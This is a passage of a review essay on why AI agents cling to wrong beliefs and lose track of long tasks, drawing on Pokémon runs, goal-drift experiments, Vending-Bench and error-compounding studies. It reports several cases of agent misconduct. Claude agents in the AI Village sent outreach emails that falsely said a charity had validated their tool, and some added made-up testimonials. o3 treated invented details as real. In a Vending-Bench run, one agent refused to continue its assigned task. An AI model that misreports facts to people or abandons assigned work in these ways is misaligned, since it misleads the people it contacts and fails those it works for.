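The game never displayed a message that contradicted the belief. Failing to find a road is weak evidence that no road exists, and much easier to explain away than a failed software test, because the road could be somewhere Claude had not yet looked. Walking through the cave to the other side would have provided stronger evidence, but Claude's strategy was to leave the cave whenever it found itself there.

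The scaffold may have made the error harder to correct. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a technical write-up of the project, quotes Anthropic as saying that the standing instructions reminded Claude to use its stored notes and not to trust its own knowledge. Such reminders help when the model misremembers the game, but here the notes were wrong, and Claude's training data almost certainly included guides that describe the correct route. If the critic was working from the same notes, its agreement would not have been independent evidence.

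Viewers reported that the critic eventually helped by recognising that Claude was going in circles, after which Claude decided to go through the cave and reached Cerulean City. Claude had spent about three days around Mt. Moon. An earlier run failed because Claude did not realise that it had to talk to a character called Bill. By the end of that run, according to one viewer, the notes consisted almost entirely of falsehoods about Claude's progress and what to do next.

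Hershey nevertheless saw an improvement over previous models. Hershey told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still act on a wrong guess for hours, but that its predecessors would have done so forever.

### How later Claude models fared

By late 2025, Mt. Moon was no longer a serious obstacle. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon*, based on a regular viewer's observations, describes a model that read its notes much more reliably than earlier versions and noticed sooner when it was repeating itself. It could usually follow a route again after writing it down, but a single wrong assumption in a note could still delay it for days.

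Claude Opus 4.5 also got stuck on its own wrong assumptions. At one of the game's gyms, it spent about four days and 8,000 reasoning steps walking in circles and trying to cut through the roof, when it needed to cut down a tree that was visible on the screen. It gave up and did other tasks for more than 13,000 steps. When it returned, it found the tree almost immediately. The earlier attempts had presumably dropped out of its context by then, which may have helped, but nobody tested this.

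Later in the same run, Opus 4.5 needed a key card that was lying on the floor of an office building, but the model was convinced that items on the ground were worthless. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that the model took just over 50,000 steps to get through the building, compared with 29,000 for everything before it. The model rarely saw the card, and when it did, it often dismissed it as an irrelevant character. Then, on one trip, it picked up the card for no apparent reason.

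Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached the last cave much faster but was stuck there for months because it did not recognise the floor switches it had to push boulders onto. Deleting a true note can do as much harm as keeping a false one. A commenter on the same account recalls that the model once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, but deleted the note while tidying its files.

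Claude finished the game in May 2026, with Opus 4.7. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* credits mostly better vision, since the model could now see the switches, and adds that it seemed quicker than Opus 4.5 to abandon a failing approach. The model's progress is hard to separate from changes to the scaffold. Hershey had added tools for zooming in on the screen and storing screenshots, and the model could now enter longer sequences of button presses, but the critic and some of the written advice were gone.

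Being quicker to give up also had a drawback. Another commenter noted that Opus 4.7 often left puzzles it could solve to do something else. In one dark tunnel, for example, it had trouble and left to fetch an item that lights the way, although the scaffold already marked where it could walk. The detour only wasted time, and in this commenter's view the model should have persisted.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Fable 5 had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the original game, using only screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. Its notes also seem to have become more useful. In *Slay the Spire*, a card game that players must restart after each defeat, letting Fable 5 keep notes in files improved its results three times as much as it did for Opus 4.8.

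These successes are weak evidence of how often the newer models form false beliefs, because all of them already know a good deal about Pokémon. *The Brave Wanderer*, which describes one user's experiments with Fable 5, attributes half of the model's fluency in *FireRed* to memorised walkthroughs. The model wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game first showed it. A model that remembers the route needs to guess less often, so it records fewer wrong guesses.

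### When the notes contradict each other

In the Mt. Moon episode, Claude had deleted notes that might have helped it see its error. But an agent can also keep making false claims when its notes contain the correct information. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes such a case from the AI Village, a project in which several AI agents, each with its own computer and internet access, pursue shared goals and talk in a group chat.

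The agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and four Claude models promoted it to charities by email. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied. One representative sent a rejection to Opus 4.1, and another sent one to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 understood that it had been rejected. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", which it took to mean that someone had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had validated the tool and that they could cite this as "social proof".

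The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and later that a senior director had tested it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the charity had fully adopted it. Even Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1's memory, which the scaffold included in every prompt, contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof and its own record of the rejection.

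Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the models' reasoning and suggests that they held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. Alternatively, because the emails were sales pitches, the models may have written whatever would make a good pitch, regardless of their notes. One way to tell which explanation is right would be to ask Opus 4.1 in neutral terms whether Heifer had accepted the tool. The MASK benchmark asks neutral questions of this kind in its test for lying, but the report does not include such a test.

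A second campaign gives some support to the sales-pitch explanation. The same agents later emailed journalists and podcast hosts about a puzzle game they had made. No agent had started by misreading a reply this time, but false claims still appeared, usually after about five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet included made-up testimonials. This kind of escalation can therefore happen without a false note, though in the Heifer case the note probably determined what the agents exaggerated.

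Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each sent seven emails. All of Gemini's were truthful, but GPT-5 made the same kinds of false claims as the Claude models. Seven emails each is too few to rank the models, especially since the Claude agents tried to send about 300 and had many more opportunities to exaggerate.

OpenAI's o3 introduced falsehoods into its notes in a different way. When it lacked a piece of information, it often invented a realistic placeholder, such as a name and password for an account it had failed to create. The scaffold compresses an agent's memory over time, and Tekofsky suspected that this could remove the record that a detail was invented. The project's staff found that o3 often made up details and later treated them as real, a habit they did not see in the other agents, but they published no counts. If the record was lost, an agent could not find the error by rereading its notes,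 because nothing in them would show that the detail was false.

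## Do models keep hold of the overall aim of a task?

While it was stuck at Mt. Moon, Claude always had the right goal, which was to reach Cerulean City, but it was wrong about where it was. People also complain more generally that language models lack a sense of direction. This could mean that they choose each step because it looks good at the time, that they stop exploring before they understand their situation, or that they lose the goal or replace it with another. Researchers have tested all three claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

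### Choosing the step that looks best

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions by searching a knowledge graph, a network in which each link joins two related things. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, an agent would go from the film to the director and then to the town. The agents always received a part of the graph that contained a valid path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure.

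The team compared four ways of choosing the next link. A single-step agent takes the link with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps several of the best-scoring partial paths. Lookahead tries out short continuations of each option before choosing. The team's method, FLARE, simulates many continuations, has a language model score how they turn out, and uses those scores to re-rate the first link. It then takes one step and plans again.

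To test for short-sightedness, the team built "myopic traps", links that score best at the first step but lead into a worse part of the graph.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

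When the researchers forced every agent to start with the correct link, the methods performed equally well, and when they forced every agent into the trap, all the methods failed. Looking ahead therefore helped mainly by keeping agents out of the trap at the first step. With GPT-4o on the harder of two main question sets, accuracy in one agent framework rose from 58.2% for single steps to 65.8% for lookahead and 73.6% for FLARE.

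Wang and colleagues also prove that a single-step agent can do arbitrarily badly. If its score ranks option *a* above option *b*, one can construct a task in which *b* leads to a reward of any size one step later and *a* leads to none. The agent picks *a* and misses the reward. Beam search also fails if enough worthless options outrank *b*, but an agent that simulates what follows each option finds the reward. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure.

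The experiments show that choosing actions by immediate appeal causes early errors that are hard to undo, but they are weak evidence that current reasoning models choose this way when left to themselves. The researchers programmed the single-step agent to take the top-scoring link, and they treat ordinary step-by-step reasoning as equivalent to this. But a reasoning model can write out the consequences of an action before it acts. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores, a model trained by reinforcement learning to think first succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for an agent using FLARE and 61.3% for a standard prompted agent. The main analysis also used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

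### Settling on a strategy too early

In the graph searches, the agents had a map. *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks with hidden rules. In one task, the agent must turn on every light in a network, but a switch may affect several lights or work only when certain others are on. The other tasks are trading stocks, running a power grid and repairing a software project whose packages conflict. Agents had up to 200 steps for the lights and 120 for the other tasks.

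The team read through 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them, the agent settled on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives. In 27, it had collected useful information but failed to use it later, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. Only two runs showed an inability to plan. (The counts add up to more than 47 because a run could have several faults.)

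Repeating a rejected action is the plainest form of persistence. Settling on a strategy too early is a different fault, because an agent that never runs the test that would expose the problem may have no direct evidence against it. The agent sees only that it isn't making progress, much as Claude did when it searched for a road that did not exist.

When Xu and colleagues told the agents the rules of the lights task, the leading models solved almost every instance. Without the rules, Gemini succeeded in 44.2% of attempts and people in 81.7%. Gemini could therefore plan its moves once it knew what the switches did, but it had difficulty finding that out. On the power grid, however, Gemini did better than people, succeeding in 30% of attempts compared with their 25%.

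The scaffold may explain some of the forgotten evidence and repeated actions. To save space, the prompts kept the agent's past actions and their results but dropped its earlier reasoning, so the agent could not reread any theory it had formed about the switches.

Planning looks like a bigger problem in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). Wang, Bai and colleagues made tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate. However, their planning category is broad and includes choosing a wrong action. In one example, an agent looking for the highest-rated answer on a web page left the page sorted by date and then cited a low-rated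 comment. Under Xu's categories, this might have counted as a failure to explore, so the two teams may disagree less than their counts suggest.

### Drifting from the assigned goal

Neither settling early nor planning badly means that an agent has lost its goal. To measure whether agents do lose it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. The standing instructions told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Simulated news stories and emails from stakeholders then pushed it towards the opposite goal. The team measured goal drift as follows:

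goal drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

If an agent invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal when nobody interferes and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. (A negative result counts as zero.)

When the instructions stated only that the goal was profit, four models from 2024 drifted by 0.51 to 0.93. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that profit was the "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore emissions. Some of the drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of vague instructions, since a fund manager would normally pay some attention to stakeholders.

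In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to their real goal of reducing emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested against its goal in 240 runs. Agents were also more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. In the version with added outside pressure, GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal when asked at the end, which suggests that it had replaced the goal rather than just pursued it badly.

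One possible cause is that the instructions were too far back in the context. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the original user messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, so the team suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour. The second test is less convincing than the first because an agent that copies gibberish makes no trades, which counts as maximum drift whatever its goal. Most of the correlations behind the explanation were also not statistically significant.

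Newer models rarely drift on their own. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they made the models continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several drifted too. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without reasoning usually drifted further. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading experiments. This supports the idea that agents copy what they find in their context, and the experiment avoids the problem with gibberish.

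The team also had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after a long temporary phase had ended. Most of them recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell the shares that their predecessor had bought for the old goal. Unclear instructions can contribute to this failure. In the pressure test, GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only after Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the whole budget, including existing shares, had to be used for that goal.

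In another experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before its standing instructions were edited to demand low emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, while the version with reasoning usually switched to the new goal. No message announced the change, so the new instructions at the top of the context appeared to have been there from the start, contradicting everything the model had done. Keeping the old goal is still a fault, but an agent could reasonably be confused.

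### Requests that arrive in pieces

A model can also settle on the wrong goal before the user has finished explaining the task. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) had a simulated user reveal complete requests piece by piece. In one example, the user asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will say three hours. The right answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting.

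Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the request was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original performance when all the pieces came in a single message. The models' best attempts were 16% worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts at the same request more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi found that models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better, and their longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

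Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the losses to a gap between what users intend and what models understand, and report that a method for closing this gap significantly reduced them. This explains the early answers well, since a model cannot allow for melting snowballs before anyone has mentioned them. It does not fully explain why performance stays lower once the model has all the information. When a final message restated the whole request, GPT-4o scored 76.6%, up from 59.1% without the reminder, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same pieces in one message at the start. Something in the earlier conversation was still lowering its score, and the most likely cause is its own premature answers.

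### Closing a business over a late delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes strange cases of agents abandoning their aim. Each agent received $500 and had to run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, but in one run it sold nothing.

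In that run, Claude had been promised a delivery on a certain day and tried to fill the machine before the goods arrived. Without checking again later, it decided that the system had failed and declared the business closed. It expressed confusion when the daily fee continued, then wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". Whenever the software prompted it to continue its mission, it refused, saying the business no longer existed.

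This is doubling down, and probably snowballing too, because Claude is unlikely to have reported a crime if it had not first believed that the business was closed. Reminding it of the aim made no difference, because it had concluded that the aim was impossible. o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro also misread deliveries and strayed from the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up too, but hundreds of messages later it worked out from the date on a delivery email that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine, and it began selling again.

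The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, but a full memory does not by itself explain why they collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

These results are now out of date. The successor test covers a full simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers. On the September 2026 leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515 over five runs. The stated margin of $1,074 is too small for any of those runs to have collapsed as Claude's did. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus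 5.5.

A newer model can still do worse because of what it believes about its situation. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs. The model recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customers' complaints were exam questions, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicion was partly correct, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. It kept the business going all year, so the problem was poor judgement rather than a forgotten aim.

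### Do long failures follow a consistent direction?

All this leaves open whether models that fail on long tasks are steadily pursuing something wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that such failures are increasingly incoherent. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

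Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and error is measured by squared distance. A model that always picks B has an error of 2 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. If it picks B, C and D equally often, its error is still 2, but the variance is 2/3 and the incoherence 1/3. If it picks A half the time and B the other half, the incoherence is 1/2.

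The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty did not fully explain the rise, because even among answers to the same question, the longer half were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but no more consistent, and perhaps less so, on the hardest ones. It is unclear whether long reasoning causes the incoherence. A model that happens to begin with an uncertain line of reasoning might think for longer and give a less predictable answer.

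These findings are compatible with persistence, because Hägele and colleagues compare the outcomes of separate runs, while persistence happens within a single run. The model that picks B, C and D equally often might guess at the start of each run and defend that guess to the end, which would make it incoherent across runs but persistent within each one. The piecemeal conversations fit this description well, since scores for the same request varied widely and the bad conversations went wrong when the model relied on an early mistake. However, a model that wandered aimlessly could produce the same variance, so the measure cannot be used to distinguish the two.

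The results do count against the stronger claim that a model pursues the same wrong aim every time it fails, but only for tasks with a known right answer and a suitable training objective. If developers train a model towards the wrong objective, the team expects consistent error to make up most of the error as models improve.

### What longer tasks imply

Menon and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the length of tasks that models can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If an agent has the same small chance at every step of making a mistake it never recovers from, that chance must be about 0.69% for it to finish 100 steps half the time, and about 0.35% for 200 steps. Each doubling in length therefore means halving the rate of unrecovered mistakes. Models could not have sustained this trend if they routinely lost their aim after a few dozen steps,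 so the general claim that they lack a sense of direction no longer holds. But the trend doesn't show whether they make fewer mistakes or recover from more of them, and a model that succeeds half the time may still persist in its mistakes when it fails.

Real work also tends to have less clearly defined aims than test tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work done by staff at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. This is a reason not to equate completing long tasks with working reliably, although a model can miss the standard without losing track of the aim.

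The newest test of this kind, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has agents think up businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money in their first 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra spent little on advertising and sold nothing, but came first with an average loss of $89 per business. Three days is too short to tell whether an agent is building towards a profit, and a ranking over that period can favour an agent that does very little.

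## Does one mistake make the next more likely?

Halving an agent's rate of unrecovered mistakes doubles the length of task it can complete, but only if every step carries the same risk. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same assumption in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where he argued that small errors compound until a long text goes wrong. If each mistake also raises the risk of another, long tasks should be even harder. Experiments show that mistakes in a model's context often raise that risk, but how much depends on the model and on whether it has to work with the faulty material.

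### If every mistake were independent

Let p be the chance that a model gets one step right. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, then:

chance of completing t steps = pᵗ

Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives the length of task that the model completes with that probability:

length = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the formula is also a reason for optimism, because raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point can make the achievable task ten times longer.

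The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant whatever has happened so far, and that the model never corrects a mistake. But a model that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its mistakes does about as well as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none, so it would reach roughly 693 steps instead of 69. Real agents do repair mistakes, or at least succeed despite them, as the software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied usually did.

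### Mistakes come in clusters

The assumption of a constant error rate also fails. Rahman and colleagues used step-by-step labels that human annotators had checked. They found that a software agent's step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If the steps were independent, the two rates would be the same.

A simple way to see what such rates imply is a two-state chain, in which the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous step was right. If e is the share of steps that are wrong in the long run, then:

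e = 0.030 × (1 − e) + 0.404 × e

Solving this gives e = 0.030 ÷ 0.626, or 4.8%. If the first step is as likely to be correct as a step that follows a correct one, a run of 28 steps, the average for software, has about a 43% chance (0.97²⁸) of containing no mistakes. If errors occurred independently at the same 4.8% rate, that chance would be about 25% (0.952²⁸).

In a Markov chain model, where the chance of a mistake depends on whether the previous step was wrong, a software agent that goes wrong makes 1.7 wrong steps in a row on average. On terminal tasks, the error rate was 5.3% after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one. At those rates, 11% of steps are wrong in the long run, and the average streak of wrong steps lasts 2.4 steps. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more runs free of mistakes and concentrates the mistakes in the others.

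### Why clusters do not prove a cause

A step can be more likely to be wrong after a mistake even if the mistake didn't cause the later error. Suppose an agent has a 1% error rate in half of its runs, where the tasks are easy, and a 50% error rate in the other half, where they are hard, and that the steps within each run are independent. If a researcher pools all the runs, a step is wrong 17.4% of the time after a correct step and 49.0% of the time after a wrong one, which is 2.8 times as often. The rates differ because a run in which the agent has just made a mistake is probably one of the hard ones.

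A more lopsided mixture reproduces the software figures almost exactly. Suppose 7.6% of runs have an error rate of 50% and the rest have 1%, again with every step independent. The pooled error rate is then 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after an error. The step-to-step rates alone therefore can't distinguish an agent whose mistakes make further mistakes more likely from an agent that faces a few very hard tasks.

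The share of flawless runs gives a rough way to tell the two apart. The chain predicts that 43% of 28-step software runs contain no mistake, and the mixture predicts 70%. The paper's figures imply a real share of roughly 56%. On terminal tasks, the chain predicts about 17% for a run of average length, but the real share was again a little over half. This gap is partly because many runs are shorter than average, and short runs are more often flawless. Even so, differences between tasks probably explain much of the clustering.

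Rahman and colleagues also used language models as judges to classify each mistake as fresh or as following from an earlier one. Fresh mistakes made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. This is closer to evidence of a cause, since the judges read what the agent was doing. But it depends on their classifications, and two judges agreed only moderately about which mistakes were fresh (Cohen's kappa of 0.64).

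An error rate that rises during a run is also ambiguous. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the small model Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, process a ledger of 400 records. One of its tasks was to flag any code it had already seen. The chance of a first mistake at this task rose from 0.19% per record in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. Earlier mistakes of the same kind can't have caused the rise, because Serval counted only runs in which the model had not yet made one. The rate rose partly because the task got harder. Codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 records earlier came up only late in the ledger, and the model missed many of them. It did not become worse at spotting codes from 5 or 40 records earlier.

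Retries raise the same problem. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a model of repeated attempts that Yang fitted to results on software repairs. In this model, the error rate is 7.1 times as high when the failed attempt is still in the context as it is in a clean attempt. Treating three attempts as independent would overstate the chance that at least one succeeds by 17.4 percentage points. But an agent normally retries only after it has failed, so hard tasks are overrepresented among the retries, which could account for some of the difference.

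### Planting mistakes in a model's history

A better test changes the number of earlier mistakes but keeps the task the same. Sinha and colleagues did this with a running sum. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model gets a word and has to add its value to the total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after both words is 57.

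The models did the separate parts of this task, looking up values and adding pairs of numbers, almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without writing any reasoning first, even the best of the seven smaller models, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on.

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This matters because one wrong number can make every later answer wrong without the model making another mistake. In Serval's ledger, for example, the model had to number the records and made no errors in 8,000 steps. Then, at around the hundredth record, Serval replaced the number in the model's own answer with one that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly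 from the altered number, so its count was still 10 too high about 20 records later, even though its history showed a jump of 11 in one step. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, the model returned to it within two steps.

To test whether earlier mistakes also lead to new ones, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with substitutes that appeared in its context as its own, and they controlled the share of wrong totals. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell from the first turn even when the history contained no mistakes, and that drop must come from the length of the context. It fell further with every increase in the share of wrong answers. The researchers call this further drop self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to err because its context contains its own earlier errors.

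Larger models stayed accurate over more turns but were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that large models are better at picking up patterns from their context, including a pattern of mistakes.

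The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Gemma 3 models that were only asked to think step by step still showed it. The Gemma 3 result is less certain, because the team had to write artificial reasoning for all the earlier turns. If they had changed only the answers, the reasoning in the history would have contradicted them, and the team would have been testing how a model handles contradictions.

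Thinking also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Of two models from 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 values and still be right at least 80% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If every step were equally reliable, GPT-5 would make about one uncorrected mistake in 9,750 steps.

Telling models to check themselves worked less well. At every turn, Sinha and colleagues asked the model to verify its previous total and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The checks made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models, which often failed to verify the total correctly and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while recalculating.

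Shortening the history was more effective. When the team kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma 3 12B, the model went longer before making a mistake, and the fewer turns they kept, the better it did. Dropping old turns removes earlier mistakes but also shortens the context, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to removing the mistakes. The method also suits this task unusually well, because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. In other tasks, dropping early turns might remove an agent's instructions or a fact it had discovered.

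### Failed solutions in the context

The running sum is easy, and the planted mistakes were just numbers, with no reasoning attached. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems and mistakes that came with an argument. Reasoning models were given problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, first alone and then with one or two failed solutions in the prompt. The prompt told the model to check each solution step by step, decide whether it was correct, and write a new one if it was not. The failed solutions came from the three open models that did best on each set of problems, so the mistakes were realistic, but often another model had made them.

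Most of the 11 models did worse when their context included a failed solution. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on problems from the 2024 AIME. GPT-5 fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, although it lost about six points on two of the other three contests. Cheng and colleagues call this effect contextual drag, meaning that a failed attempt in the context makes similar errors more likely in new attempts.

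The AIME figures come from just ten problems, because the team kept only those that the models writing the drafts sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The evidence is firmer on a set of 653 arithmetic puzzles, where GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 41.6%. Accuracy generally fell further with more failed drafts. Qwen3-32B solved 78.5% of the puzzles with no draft, 43.4% with one and 25.5% with two.

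The instruction to check the draft also matters, at least for the GPT-OSS models. The table shows the percentage of the 2024 AIME problems that six open models solved under four conditions. In the third condition, the prompt stated that the draft's answer was incorrect.

| Model | No draft | Failed draft, told to check it | Same, with the draft labelled incorrect | Failed draft, not told to check it |
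|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 57.5 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 53.1 | 60.6 | 56.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 41.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 43.8 |

Across the four contests, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 50.7% with no draft, 40.1% with a failed draft, and 17.5% with a failed draft and an instruction to check it. About two-thirds of the drop therefore appeared only when the prompt asked for a check, and the reason is unclear. The other four models in the table did about equally badly with and without the instruction, so the draft itself seems to be responsible for their drop.

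### Measuring the pull of a wrong draft

A failed draft could lower the score by distracting the model, even if the new attempts don't resemble it. To measure the resemblance, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, the source of the 653 puzzles. The player has to make 24 from four given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once.

Any such solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever two branches meet. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Each change adds, removes or relabels one number or operation.

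Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the failed draft is (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which makes 25. The solution (6 × 4) × (3 − 2) is one change away from the draft, with the plus sign replaced by a multiplication sign. The solution (6 × 2) + (4 × 3) is four changes away. Both make 24, so a small distance indicates that an answer resembles the failed draft, not that the answer is wrong.

The models' solutions were closer to a failed draft when they had it in context than when they hadn't seen it. The gap remained even after the researchers removed the prompt's permission to reuse sound ideas, so the models do follow the draft's structure. The measure can't show how much of this is harmful, because staying close to a failed attempt is sometimes the quickest way to a right answer, as in the example.

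### Labels, cleaned drafts and retraining

Telling the models that the draft was bad did not solve the problem, as it should have if they went wrong only because they mistook a bad draft for a good one. Cheng and colleagues repeated the word "incorrect" throughout the prompt and told the models not to copy the draft's answer. This recovered about 30% to 60% of the loss in the Nemotron and Qwen3 models (see table), but it did nothing for GPT-OSS-20B and made GPT-OSS-120B much worse. The labelled prompt still told the models to check the draft, however, so the results for these last two may reflect that instruction more than the label.

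On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, five of the six models did better with a labelled draft than with no draft, probably because the label rules out one of the options. Models don't get this advantage on a contest problem where the answer could be any number.

The team's first remedy was to clean the draft before using it. In one version, the model revised the draft and solved the problem with the revision in its context. In the other, it wrote a general plan without seeing the draft, used the plan to pick out the draft's useful steps, and solved the problem with only those steps. The second version was more reliable, probably because the mistake had not affected the plan. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% with no draft, 26.7% with the original draft, 33.3% with the revised draft, and 43.7% with only the selected steps.

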